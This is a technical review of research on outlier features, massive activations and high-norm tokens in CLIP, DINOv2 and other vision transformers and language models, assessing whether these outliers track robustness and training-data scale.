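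Crabbé and colleagues suggest that developers could use outlier features to get a rough idea of a model's robustness without collecting shifted test images. This would be most useful when nobody knows in advance how the images will change. In their data, high kurtosis identifies encoders with positive effective robustness, but low kurtosis is much less informative. The fine-tuned CoCa ViT-L/14 and OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet50 both have an effective robustness of 21 points, but the CoCa model's kurtosis is 4.6 and the ResNet50's is 73.6. The fine-tuned DataComp ViT-B/16 has a lower kurtosis (3.1) than the supervised ViT-B/16 but is 13 points more robust.

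Among the zero-shot encoders, higher kurtosis does not reliably mean greater robustness either. The LAION-2B ViT-B/32 is slightly more robust than OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but its kurtosis is about a sixth as high.

### Privileged directions

Crabbé and colleagues tested whether the classifiers use the outlier features by looking for privileged directions, which have far more weight than average in both the encoder's output and the classifier matrix $W$. Fine-tuned and supervised encoders use a $W$ learned from labels, while for zero-shot encoders the rows of $W$ are the text encoder's vectors for the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

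Singular value decomposition rewrites the matrix as a sum,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each term is the component of the encoder's output $h$ along the direction $v_i$, multiplied by the strength $\sigma_i$ and by $u_i$, a fixed pattern of scores across the classes. An outlier feature that lies along directions $W$ maps to zero does not appear in any of these terms.

An outlier feature raises a direction's importance score by raising the direction's average cosine with the encoder's outputs. For example, the vector with one entry of 18 and 511 entries of unit-variance noise has a length of about 29. Its cosine with the outlier's axis is 18/29, or about 0.62, while its cosine with an ordinary axis is typically about 0.03. If the classifier gave every axis the same strength, the outlier's axis would have an importance score more than 20 times as high as an ordinary axis.

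Every zero-shot encoder had at least one privileged direction, and most had only one, with an importance orders of magnitude greater than that of most other directions. The fine-tuned encoders usually had one too, but it was less important, and the supervised encoders had none. Privileged directions, unlike kurtosis, therefore distinguish fine-tuned from supervised encoders. Fine-tuning strengthened the privileged direction only in the two YFCC-15M ResNets. Crabbé and colleagues suspected that this was because the zero-shot versions were so inaccurate, at 32% and 34% on ImageNet.

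They next tested whether these directions account for the encoders' performance. They set the strengths $\sigma_i$ to zero one after another, starting with the smallest, and measured accuracy and effective robustness as they went. Removing 80% of the directions did not substantially affect either measure. In the first version, they concluded that the remaining 20%, which include the privileged directions, explain the high robustness.

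This experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. Pruning 80% of the directions in a 512-entry output leaves about 100, and only one or a few of those are privileged. The result shows that most of the weak directions are dispensable, but a direct test would remove the privileged direction and keep the rest. In the final version of the paper, Crabbé and colleagues repeated the pruning on fine-tuned and supervised encoders. These could also lose 80% of their directions with little effect, so the paper no longer treats tolerance to pruning as a sign of robustness.

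One remaining difference was that the supervised encoders lost ImageNet accuracy faster than the others when Crabbé and colleagues removed more than 80% of the directions. The strongest few directions of a zero-shot encoder apparently separate the ImageNet classes better than those of a supervised encoder, even though the supervised ResNet50 is more accurate when both models are intact.

### Counting concepts

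Crabbé and colleagues also studied what the directions represent, using Broden, a collection of 63,305 images that illustrate 1,197 concepts. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials, colours, textures and scenes such as a street.

For each concept, Crabbé and colleagues ran equal numbers of images with and without it through the encoder. They ranked the images by how far each output extended along a given direction $v_i$. If the images with the concept rank at the top, the direction detects the concept well. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 when every image with the concept comes before every image without it, and about 0.5 when the order is random. They counted a concept as encoded if at least one direction scored 0.9 or more. Other thresholds, such as 0.85, led to the same conclusions.

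The privileged directions of OpenAI's zero-shot encoders mostly responded to regular patterns. In both vision transformers, the three best-detected concepts were "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". In the ResNet50 they included "knitted" and "chequered". After fine-tuning, the strongest concepts were places, such as a tennis court for the ViT-B/32 and a mountain pass for the ResNet50. This shift from patterns to places was common but not universal among encoders trained on other data. For example, the top concepts for the zero-shot LAION-400M ViT-B/16 were already places ("temple", "courtyard" and "cabana").

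In the first version, Crabbé and colleagues also reported that robust encoders represent more concepts overall. These are the counts for OpenAI's encoders and the supervised encoders of the same designs:

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 507 | 311 | 418 |
| ResNet101 | 489 | 323 | 397 |
| ViT-B/16 | 702 | 555 | 635 |
| ViT-B/32 | 689 | 557 | 559 |

The zero-shot encoder has the highest count in every row, and the same was true for the other training sets. Crabbé and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested single coordinates of the output instead of the classifier's directions. OpenAI's zero-shot ResNet50 encoded 395 concepts, and its fine-tuned version encoded 331. The encoders share many concepts, though. In the ViT-B/16, 516 concepts appeared in all three versions, and only 77 were unique to the zero-shot version.

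But more robust encoders do not always encode more concepts. OpenAI's fine-tuned encoders are 8 to 14 points above the line and the supervised encoders are at most 2 points above it, yet the supervised encoders encode more concepts. Training data also affects the number of concepts, in a way that has little to do with robustness. The zero-shot ResNet50 trained on YFCC-15M encodes 652 concepts, compared with 507 for OpenAI's, although OpenAI's is three times as robust.

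Encoders with many concepts tend to represent several of them along the same direction, which makes the direction hard to interpret. The average number of concepts per direction ranged from 3 in OpenAI's ResNet50 to 16 in the LAION-2B ViT-B/16.

### What the ImageNet-Captions control changed

The first version offered outlier features, privileged directions and a large number of concepts as signs of robustness. All three separated zero-shot CLIP encoders from encoders whose last training step was labelled classification on ImageNet-1k. These groups differ in robustness, but also in their training images and in whether they learned from captions. Any of the three signs could therefore have come from learning from captions and been unrelated to robustness.

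Separating these possibilities requires a CLIP encoder that is not robust, and Fang and colleagues had shown how to get one. They trained a CLIP ResNet50 on ImageNet-Captions, and a classifier with the same image encoder on the same images with labels instead of captions. The classifier was more accurate on ImageNet (48.7% against 31.5%), but on most of the shifted datasets, both models were close to the same line relating accuracy there to accuracy on ImageNet. Initializing the ImageNet-Captions model with the text encoder from OpenAI's trained CLIP model raised its accuracy but did not make it more robust.

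For the final version, Crabbé and colleagues added the three ImageNet-Captions encoders. These score 25%, 27% and 28% on ImageNet and 9% or 10% on the shifted sets. The line predicts about 9% to 10% on the shifted sets at these ImageNet accuracies, so the three encoders have close to zero effective robustness.

None of the three encoders had outlier features. The other two signs were less reliable. The encoders trained on titles, or on titles and descriptions, represented an average of 10.5 concepts per direction, about as many as some of the robust encoders. The encoder also trained on tags represented barely more than the supervised ResNet50. Since all three were trained on nearly the same pictures, Crabbé and colleagues concluded that the number of concepts is more closely related to the training text than to robustness.

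The result for privileged directions is less clear. In the main text, Crabbé and colleagues write that the ImageNet-Captions encoders have privileged directions but no outlier features, and conclude that privileged directions are not a sign of robustness. In an appendix, however, they write that these encoders have a few directions only slightly above the bulk, and none that stands far apart as in the web-trained encoders. They set no numerical cutoff for "privileged", so both descriptions can be true of the same data. Under a stricter definition, only encoders that had trained on web data, including the fine-tuned ones, would have privileged directions, and this would still distinguish them from the non-robust encoders.

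Crabbé and colleagues attribute the privileged directions in the ImageNet-Captions encoders to the classifier, which comes from the text encoder. The classifier can produce such a direction if its vectors for different class names resemble one another. For example, if the 1,000 class vectors have length 1 and an average cosine similarity of 0.5, the squared strengths of all directions add up to 1,000, and the direction that the vectors share accounts for about 500. Its strength is about $\sqrt{500}$, or 22, while the other 511 directions in a 512-entry output have strengths of about 1. The shared direction would count as privileged even if the image encoder had no outlier features. It would also have little effect on which class scores highest, because it adds nearly the same amount to every score.

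Crabbé and colleagues therefore still considered only one of the three signs, outlier features, an indication of robustness, and they proposed the data-scale explanation in the same version. But the control used only one design, trained on fewer than half a million images, and the resulting encoders had less than half the ImageNet accuracy of OpenAI's ResNet50.

Crabbé and colleagues are also more cautious in the final version about how common outlier features are. They first wrote that robust models "all have outlier features", but now write that "many" do, and that they found none in models that are not robust.

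They had already tested one candidate, NoCLIP, in an appendix to the first version. NoCLIP is a ViT-B/16 that Fang and colleagues built to find out whether robustness requires captions. They first trained it on the pictures in YFCC-15M, without the captions, to match differently altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it to classify about 1.7 million of these pictures, using labels they had assigned by searching the titles and descriptions for ImageNet class names. NoCLIP has an effective robustness of 4 points and encodes 621 concepts, but its kurtosis is only 3.4.

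Crabbé and colleagues argued that NoCLIP still fits the pattern because it has privileged directions, but the ImageNet-Captions results later weakened that argument. The final version of their paper leaves out NoCLIP. NoCLIP's low kurtosis is hard to interpret because its last training step was classification training on labelled data, and such a step lowered kurtosis to between 3 and 5 in all the CLIP and CoCa encoders tested. NoCLIP may have had outlier features before that step, but Crabbé and colleagues reported kurtosis only for the finished model.

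## What "data scale" means and whether outliers track it

Crabbé and colleagues offer their explanation of outlier features as a hypothesis, in a single paragraph. As a numbered argument, it runs like this:

1. Many image encoders trained on web data have outlier features.
2. Encoders of the same designs trained on ImageNet-1k do not.
3. Both findings hold for ResNets as well as vision transformers, so outlier features do not require a transformer.
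4. CLIP encoders trained on ImageNet-Captions lack outlier features, so captions alone do not produce them.
5. Therefore, larger and more diverse training data produces them.

The kurtosis values in the previous section support premise 1. The next section, on vision transformers, tests premise 2. The two after it cover whether outliers need a transformer (premise 3) and whether they need language (premise 4). The section on optimisers and training settings tests the assumption that the two groups of encoders differ in no other relevant way.

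Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is hard to test because "larger and more diverse" describes several properties of the data that usually change together.

### What grows along with a training set

The simplest meaning of "data scale" is the number of training examples. Crabbé and colleagues write that the encoders with outlier features were typically trained on data several orders of magnitude larger and more diverse than ImageNet. LAION-2B has about 1,800 times as many images as ImageNet-1k, and OpenAI's dataset and LAION-400M each have slightly over 300 times as many. But CC-12M and YFCC-15M are only about 10 and 12 times as large as ImageNet-1k, and encoders trained on them already have a kurtosis of 7 to 8.

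A large dataset can have little diversity, as a million frames from one security camera would. Crabbé and colleagues give no measure of diversity, so it is unclear what several orders of magnitude more of it would mean. A researcher could separate the effects of size and diversity by training a CLIP encoder on a random sample of YFCC-15M the size of ImageNet-Captions. The sample would have the same mix of subjects as the full set but 1/32 of the pictures. If the encoder still had outlier features, a large training set would not be necessary to produce them. No one seems to have published such an experiment on image encoders.

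Larger datasets also usually mean longer training. The two supervised ResNets that Crabbé and colleagues trained made 90 passes over ImageNet-1k, or about 115 million images counting repeats. A single pass over OpenAI's 400 million pairs covers more than three times as many. Training for the same number of passes does not remove this difference. *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) compares two small vision transformers that each made 300 passes over their training data. One trained on ImageNet-1k and the other on ImageNet-22k, so the second processed about 11 times as many images. Kuang and Wong note that the two models differ in both data and total training time.

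Crabbé and colleagues add the qualification that the data has to be larger and more diverse "in comparison to the evaluation dataset". Taken literally, this means the same encoder could have outlier features when tested on a narrow set of images but not on a broad one. Crabbé and colleagues measured kurtosis only on ImageNet images, so their results do not test this.

Evidence from language models makes it doubtful that outliers track data scale. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the attention regardless of their meaning. The sink is usually the first token of a text, and it tends to carry the massive activations. Gu and colleagues measured how many attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention, gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average.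 In LLaMA2-7B, 92% of the heads did so on ordinary text and 90% on random sequences of tokens. The results also barely differed across 17 domains of text. These sinks therefore seem to be a property of the trained network that the test data has little effect on.

The qualification makes more sense for robustness, which researchers measure against a reference dataset. Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge that no model was significantly more robust than the others in an earlier comparison that used YFCC-15M as a reference alongside ImageNet. Adding a reference changes a model's robustness score but not its weights.

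### Do larger training sets give larger outliers?

If dataset size causes outlier features, one might expect more data to produce larger outliers. Crabbé and colleagues do not compare outliers by dataset size, but the kurtosis values in the first version of their paper allow a rough comparison. The table orders these values by training set size.

| Training set | Size relative to ImageNet-1k | ResNet50 | ResNet101 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
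|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k (labels) | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| CC-12M | 10 | 8.2 | – | – | – |
| YFCC-15M | 12 | 8.0 | 7.3 | – | – |
| OpenAI's data | 310 | 73.6 | 32.1 | 81.0 | 74.6 |
| LAION-400M | 320 | – | – | 10.9 | 19.5 |
| LAION-2B | 1,800 | – | – | 25.2 | 12.1 |

The ResNets fit the expected pattern. Kurtosis rises from 8.0 with YFCC-15M to 73.6 with OpenAI's data in the ResNet50, and from 7.3 to 32.1 in the ResNet101. But OpenAI's dataset is the only large one in these two columns, and encoders trained on it have the highest kurtosis in every design.

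The vision transformer results suggest that something other than dataset size caused those high values. OpenAI's data and LAION-400M are almost equal in size, but the ViT-B/16 has a kurtosis of 81.0 when trained on OpenAI's data and 10.9 when trained on LAION-400M. The datasets' makers selected image-text pairs differently, and different teams trained the encoders, so the cause could be the content of the data or the training settings.

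LAION-400M and LAION-2B make a better comparison, because the same organisation built both from web pages in a similar way. LAION-2B has 5.6 times as many pairs. Kurtosis is higher with the larger set in the ViT-B/16 (25.2 against 10.9) but lower in the ViT-B/32 (12.1 against 19.5).

The table leaves out DataComp because Crabbé and colleagues do not give the sizes of their DataComp training sets. The two DataComp encoders may also have been trained on different sets. Moving from a ViT-B/16 to the larger ViT-L/14 raises ImageNet accuracy by 16 points (from 63% to 79%) with DataComp, but by only 4 to 7 points with the OpenAI and LAION datasets.

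Each cell in the table is also a single trained encoder, and chance alone could produce sizeable differences. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Three versions of Pythia-410m, a model with 410 million parameters, shared none of their three largest feature dimensions. The number of dominant dimensions also ranged from one to three across seeds. If three equal entries dominate a vector instead of one, its maximum kurtosis falls to about a third, a bigger change than either difference between LAION-400M and LAION-2B. Nobody knows whether CLIP encoders vary this much, but without repeated runs those differences are weak evidence for or against an effect of data scale.

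Outlier features might still appear only above a certain dataset size, and depend on other factors beyond that. Kurtosis is about 3 in the ImageNet-Captions encoders, which were trained on fewer than half a million pairs, and about 8 in the ResNet50 trained on the 12 million pairs of CC-12M, so the threshold could lie between these sizes. But the two datasets also differ in their images and text, and Crabbé and colleagues did not test any CLIP encoders trained on an intermediate number of pairs.

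### Robustness as evidence about the cause

Research on robustness also supports the data explanation. Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training data. Crabbé and colleagues then found outlier features only in robust encoders, and they suggest that the type of training data is the root cause of both robustness and outlier features.

Fang and colleagues had considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness:

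- the number of training images
- the distribution of those images, meaning what kinds of pictures the dataset contains and in what proportions
- captions during training
- text prompts at test time, such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name
- the contrastive loss, which compares matching and mismatched pairs

The ImageNet-Captions models, described in the previous section, were evidence against captions as the cause of effective robustness. Fang and colleagues tested whether prompts were the cause by running more than a hundred experiments with different templates and class names. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing a model's predictions with random guesses had the same effect. They tested the role of the loss by evaluating models trained on ImageNet with contrastive methods and no text, and found little or no effective robustness.

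Changing the training images did affect robustness. Two models trained on YFCC-15M had higher effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet. The CLIP model scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted datasets. NoCLIP, which learned from the same images without a language model, scored 35.7% and 18.8%.

Taori and colleagues and another group had earlier trained models on random subsets of a dataset. The smaller subsets changed the models' accuracy but not their effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues ruled out the number of training images as a cause.

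This is a problem for the data-scale claim. If outlier features have the same cause as robustness, that cause is the distribution of the images, not their number, which can support an explanation based on diversity but counts against one based on size. If the number of images does cause outlier features, then robustness has a different cause, and the work on robustness is no longer evidence for the claim.

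The evidence for diversity is also indirect. Fang and colleagues compared a few datasets and described the training distribution of the robust models as more diverse, but they did not measure diversity or increase it in steps. All of YFCC-15M and much of ImageNet come from Flickr. The two differ mainly in selection, since ImageNet-1k contains pictures chosen to fit 1,000 classes. A gap in robustness between models trained on them could come from greater diversity or from another effect of that selection.

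Across the 12 zero-shot encoders in the first version of the paper, the rank correlation between kurtosis and effective robustness, calculated from the published values, is about 0.6 (1 would mean that both rank the encoders in the same order). Most of this correlation comes from the three encoders trained on CC-12M and YFCC-15M, which have low kurtosis and relatively low robustness. Among the other nine, the correlation is close to zero, so the link between outlier features and robustness is weaker than the overall figure suggests.

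Even a stronger correlation would not separate the effect of dataset size from the effects of other differences. The web-trained and ImageNet-trained encoders also differ in the variety and source of their images, and in most cases in how long they were trained. Each of these differences, including size, would correlate with both robustness and outlier features across the two groups, even if it caused only one of them or neither.

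### Model size and training time

Comparing language models trained on the same data can show how much outliers vary for other reasons. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of nine language models from the research group EleutherAI. The models have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same collection of text. EleutherAI also released 154 checkpoints of each model, which are copies saved at different points during 143,000 training steps.

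At each checkpoint, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues passed ten text sequences through the model and divided the largest activation in each layer by that layer's median. They did not use Sun and colleagues' thresholds, because the smallest models have activations that stand out clearly but never reach 100.

None of the models had massive activations before training. By the end of training, the ratio had reached 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in the largest. It rose steeply with model size up to about 1 billion parameters, levelled off, and rose again above 6 billion. With the same training data, the ratio was almost 40 times as high in the largest model as in the smallest.

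Model size may matter less in image encoders. Baxevanakis and colleagues found roughly as many high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP-B as in the much larger OpenCLIP-H, or more. Crabbé and colleagues compared web-trained and ImageNet-trained encoders of the same design, so model size cannot explain the difference they found.

Training time is harder to rule out. In Pythia, the ratio followed one of two patterns. In the first few and last one or two layers, it typically rose quickly, peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then declined. In the middle layers, it kept rising more and more slowly and had not peaked when training ended. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted both patterns with one formula,

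$$f(t) = A\,e^{-\lambda x}\ln x + K, \qquad x = \gamma t + t_0,$$

where $t$ is the training step and the other five letters are constants fitted separately for each layer. The logarithm produces the slowing rise, the exponential factor produces the later decline, and $K$ is the level that the ratio eventually approaches. The curve peaks where $\lambda x \ln x = 1$, so a small $\lambda$ can put the peak beyond the end of training. Across 188 layers, the formula accounted for 98% of the variation over time on average. It describes the curves well, but Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues leave open why they have this shape.

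Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five constants from features of the architecture, such as the layer's position and the number of attention heads. On layers held out for testing, the best methods explained about 85% of the variation in $K$ and 66% in $\lambda$, but only about 6% in $\gamma$, which largely controls when the ratio peaks. They conclude that model design governs massive activations, which are not merely a quirk of optimisation or the dataset. But all their models trained on the same text, so the study can't show how much the text matters.

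The ratio can rise even while the largest activation shrinks, if the median falls faster. McClendon and colleagues found this in one layer of a 51-million-parameter model they trained. The largest activation peaked around step 20,000 and then shrank, but the ratio climbed steadily to about 400.

They also found that outliers can become more dominant during training. In Pythia-410m, the three largest feature dimensions accounted for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000. When a few entries dominate a vector, kurtosis grows roughly with the square of their share of the squared length. If the balance among the three dimensions stayed the same, the token's kurtosis would have roughly tripled, even though the architecture and training dataset did not change.

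Part of this growth could still come from data, since a later checkpoint has also processed more text. Outliers can take time to develop in image encoders too. In a large DINOv2 model, high-norm tokens appeared only about a third of the way through training. An encoder trained on ImageNet-1k may therefore lack outliers because its training was too short. Training it longer on the same images would test this directly.

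### Changing only the amount of data

An experiment by Gu and colleagues on small language models comes closest to testing dataset size by itself. They trained models with about 60 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors. The standard model trained on 5 billion tokens of text, and others trained on smaller amounts, down to 50 million. Every model trained for 20,000 steps of a million tokens each, or 20 billion tokens in total, so the standard model went through its text about 4 times and the model with the least text went through its text 400 times.

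In the standard model, 18% of attention heads had a sink at the first token. In the models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens, the share stayed below 1% throughout training. Since the design and the number of steps were the same, this is good evidence that the amount of distinct data can matter.

Gu and colleagues argue that overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text, does not explain why the small-data models had so few sinks. The two models trained on the least text began to overfit between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and had almost no sinks at any point. But sinks first appeared in the standard model in the same interval, so the small-data models may have started to overfit just when sinks would otherwise have formed. The timing therefore does not rule out overfitting as the cause.

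How far the result applies to outlier activations is also uncertain, because Gu and colleagues report only attention sinks for these runs, and a model can have sinks without massive activations. When they gave the attention heads an extra learned key, a vector that can absorb attention without belonging to any token, the sink moved to that key and the massive activations disappeared. A ResNet without attention layers cannot have an attention sink.

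The composition of the data may matter separately from its amount. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that on ordinary prose, Llama 2 usually has sinks at both the start marker and the first delimiter, such as a full stop, while Llama 3.1 has one only at the start marker. The paper suggests this is because about 17% of Llama 3.1's training data was code, compared with at most 8% for Llama 2. Delimiters carry meaning in code, so a model trained on a lot of it may be less able to use them as sinks. This is a conjecture, and the amount of data could also explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 trained on almost eight times as many tokens.

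Among image encoders, Kuang and Wong's comparison of ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-22k comes closest to testing the effect of data scale, although they studied quantisation and did not measure activations directly. They include two small versions of DeiT3, a supervised vision transformer. One was trained only on ImageNet-1k, for 400 passes, and the other was trained for 90 passes over ImageNet-22k and then 50 over ImageNet-1k. In both versions, they describe bright spots in the attention maps at irrelevant parts of the image, which they liken to high-norm tokens. Kuang and Wong suggest long training as a plausible contributor because the models are small.

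Large outliers make it harder to reduce a model to 4-bit precision without losing accuracy. At that precision, the ImageNet-22k version lost 17 points of accuracy and the ImageNet-1k version lost 14. The larger dataset may have produced stronger outliers, but the ImageNet-22k version also processed more than twice as many images in total, and the two versions used different data augmentation (random changes made to each picture during training). Bright spots in an attention map are also weak evidence of outliers, because Baxevanakis and colleagues found such spots on patches whose vectors were not unusually long.

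## Vision transformers with and without outliers

The second premise of the data-scale argument is that encoders trained on ImageNet-1k lack outlier features. Crabbé and colleagues based this on four supervised encoders, two of them vision transformers, and measured only the final output vectors. Other researchers have studied vision transformers trained in other ways and examined their inner layers too. Some models trained only on ImageNet-1k have outliers, and some trained on far more data seem to lack them.

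Model size matters in many of these comparisons. Model names indicate size with S for small, B for base, L for large, H for huge and g for giant. A ViT-S has about 22 million parameters, a ViT-B 86 million, a ViT-L 300 million and a ViT-g 1.1 billion.

### CLIP, DINOv2 and the masked autoencoder

Sun and colleagues compared ViT-L encoders from DINOv2, MAE (masked autoencoder) and OpenAI's CLIP. In the second-to-last layer, CLIP and DINOv2 each had a few massive activations (fewer than four per image), while MAE had none. CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, DINOv2 on 142 million, and MAE on the images in ImageNet-1k, without their labels. The result fits the data-scale claim, and Crabbé and colleagues cite it as support.

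This is weak support, because MAE was the only family in the comparison trained on ImageNet-1k. MAE also has a different training task, reconstructing the pixels of missing patches, so replacing a patch's local content with other information may hurt its training performance more than CLIP's. The comparison can't separate the effect of this task from the effect of the data.

Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in two smaller models, MAE ViT-B and DINOv2 ViT-S. The data-scale claim would predict the result for MAE ViT-B but not for DINOv2 ViT-S, which was trained on the same 142 million images as DINOv2 ViT-L. A large and varied training set was evidently not enough to produce massive activations in a small network.

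MAE ViT-L also has another kind of outlier. One of its 1,024 feature dimensions, number 927, had uniformly large values at all tokens. This closely resembles an outlier feature in the original sense, whereas massive activations occur at only a few tokens. The dimension may not meet the full criteria of Dettmers and colleagues, which require large values in at least a quarter of the layers, since Sun and colleagues describe it in only one layer. Still, the model Crabbé and colleagues cite as evidence for their claim seems to have the kind of outlier they studied, even though it was not trained on web-scale data.

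Crabbé and colleagues could answer that they measured the encoder's output, not the layer before it. The last layer can remove an outlier, as it does with the massive activations of DINOv2 ViT-L. Neither group reports the kurtosis of MAE's output, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

### High-norm tokens in DINOv2

Darcet and colleagues began with the problem that LOST, a method for finding the main object in a photograph, worked much less well with DINOv2 than with DINO, its 2021 predecessor. DINO learned without labels, yet its attention maps followed the outlines of objects, and LOST relied on this property. On one standard test, LOST located an object correctly in 61.9% of images with DINO but in only 35.3% with DINOv2, even though DINOv2 is better at most other tasks.

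The cause was high-norm tokens. In DINO ViT-B/16, the norms of the patch tokens formed a single group. In DINOv2 ViT-g, a small separate group of tokens had norms roughly ten times higher than the rest. Darcet and colleagues also compared six sizes of DINOv2, from "tiny" to giant, and found high-norm tokens only in the three largest, ViT-L and up.

The high-norm tokens tended to be on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background. To find out what information these tokens carried, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2 ViT-g. The classifiers received either an ordinary token or a high-norm one:

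| Task | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch in the image | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet-1k class of the image | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |

A high-norm token therefore contains less information about its own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. This explanation depends on model size and training length but does not require a web-scale dataset.

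The training code also affected where the high-norm tokens appeared. To process small crops during training, DINOv2 shrinks its table of learned patch positions from 16 by 16 to 7 by 7. The original code did this without smoothing, and the high-norm tokens appeared in vertical stripes. At some positions, more than 20% of tokens had a high norm. When Darcet and colleagues added smoothing, the stripes disappeared but the high-norm tokens remained.

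The contrast between DINO and DINOv2 may come from data scale, model size or training task, since the models differ in all three. DINO trained on ImageNet-1k, and DINOv2 trained on more than a hundred times as many images. The DINOv2 model in that comparison also has about 13 times as many parameters as the DINO model, and it learned an additional task, matching the teacher's output for hidden patches.

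### Outliers after training on ImageNet-22k

Darcet and colleagues also trained three models, each with and without extra register tokens. The first was a ViT-B trained with labels on ImageNet-22k using DeiT-III. The second was a DINOv2 ViT-L trained on the same dataset without labels. The third was a CLIP-style ViT-B/16 trained with the OpenCLIP code on licensed images and text from Shutterstock. All three had high-norm patch tokens only when trained without registers.

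These results show that high-norm tokens can appear without captions or hundreds of millions of images. But they do not refute the data-scale claim, because ImageNet-22k has 14 million images, about as many as CC-12M and YFCC-15M, which were enough to raise the kurtosis of CLIP encoders.

Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine which aspects of training cause the outlier tokens. They named model size and training length as factors, and thought the training method also played a part, because OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models had outliers at size B while DINOv2 models had them only from size L upwards.

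### The 2026 reassessment

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the analysis on public models, including smaller ones, and plotted the norms of output tokens for 5,000 ImageNet-1k test images. Three of these models show how much the distributions can differ:

- In OpenCLIP-B, trained on LAION-2B, the norms formed two clear groups, a large one with low norms and a small one with high norms.
- In DeiT3-S, they formed one lopsided group. Most were between 200 and 900, with a long tail up to 1,400.
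- In DINOv2-B, they formed one narrow, symmetric group.

The main text of the paper counts DeiT3-S among the models with outliers, but the appendix describes its tail as visual noise rather than clear artefacts. The appendix is more convincing, because a norm of 1,400 is only about one and a half times the upper end of the main range, whereas the outliers in DINOv2 ViT-g had about ten times the norm of ordinary tokens.

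The results for DeiT3-M, a medium-sized version, are also mixed. The main text reports many artefacts in its norm maps, while the appendix reports no unusually high or low norms in the final map. Yet the 2% of tokens with the highest norms carried more information about the whole image. A classifier trained on one of them identified the image's class 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.2% for an ordinary token. In DINOv2-S, which has no outliers in its norm maps, the accuracies were closer, at 57.0% and 55.6%. A network can apparently gather information about the whole image in certain tokens without giving those tokens much higher norms than the rest.

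#### Which data the models learned from

DINO was trained on ImageNet-1k without labels. Baxevanakis and colleagues state that both DINO and DINOv2 were trained on LVD-142M, but DINO came out in 2021, two years before Oquab and colleagues introduced that dataset along with DINOv2. DINO's lack of outliers supports the data-scale claim, but it would count against the claim if the model had been trained on 142 million images.

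The training data for the DeiT3 models is less certain. Baxevanakis and colleagues list ImageNet-1k, but their introduction mentions DeiT3 as an example of a model trained on ImageNet-22k, and both versions of the model are public.

Kuang and Wong saw bright spots in the attention maps of both versions of DeiT3-S but none in those of DeiT-S, an older model with the same architecture, trained on ImageNet-1k with a different procedure. Since DeiT-S and the ImageNet-1k version of DeiT3-S were trained on the same images, the difference between them must come from the training procedure or from chance. The two procedures differ in the optimiser, the number of passes over the data and the random changes made to the images, among other settings. However, the bright spots are only weak evidence of outliers.

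#### Does DINOv2-B lack outliers?

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) found outlier tokens in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-B, using a norm cutoff of 100 chosen after inspecting the distribution. The model's output norms, however, form a single group. On their own, they could be strong evidence against the data-scale claim, because DINOv2-B trained on web-scale data.

Two of their experiments suggest that the tokens above the cutoff are special, which the cutoff alone does not show. In the first, they took two crops from each of 1,000 images, shifted by one patch across and one patch down, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels. They measured how far the network's attention moved within the shared area, separately for outlier tokens and ordinary ones, using the earth mover's distance. This is the average distance that attention has to move to turn one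 map into the other. In DINOv2-B it was 7.0 patch widths for outlier tokens and 0.6 for ordinary ones. The outliers moved to different patches even though the shared pixels had not changed, so a patch's own content does not alone determine whether it becomes an outlier.

In the second experiment, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each token's vector from a few learned components. For DINOv2-B, it left 3.9% of the variation among all tokens unexplained, but only 0.1% of the variation among outlier tokens, so the outliers seem to share a simple structure that sets them apart. For DeiT3-S, the figures were closer, at 12.3% and 8.1%. This fits the distribution that Baxevanakis and colleagues found, which was skewed but not split into separate groups.

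DINOv2-B therefore probably has high-norm tokens whose norms shrink in the last layer. It is a counterexample only if outliers must be present in the output to count. Evidence on the other side has the same problem, because a model trained on ImageNet-1k can also appear free of outliers when researchers examine only its output.

### Swin and PVT

Baxevanakis and colleagues also tested two hierarchical designs, which merge small patches into a coarser grid in several stages. Swin limits attention to small windows of the image. PVT lets patches attend to a reduced version of the whole image and adds convolutions between and inside its stages. The tested versions were trained on ImageNet-1k with labels, and the models shown in the published norm maps all have fewer than 90 million parameters.

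PVT is the better counterexample. In every size except the smallest, its output norms formed two distinct groups, the same pattern used to identify high-norm tokens in DINOv2 ViT-g. PVT-b2, one of the models with this pattern, has only 25.4 million parameters. High-norm tokens can therefore arise in a network trained only on ImageNet-1k and not much larger than a ViT-S.

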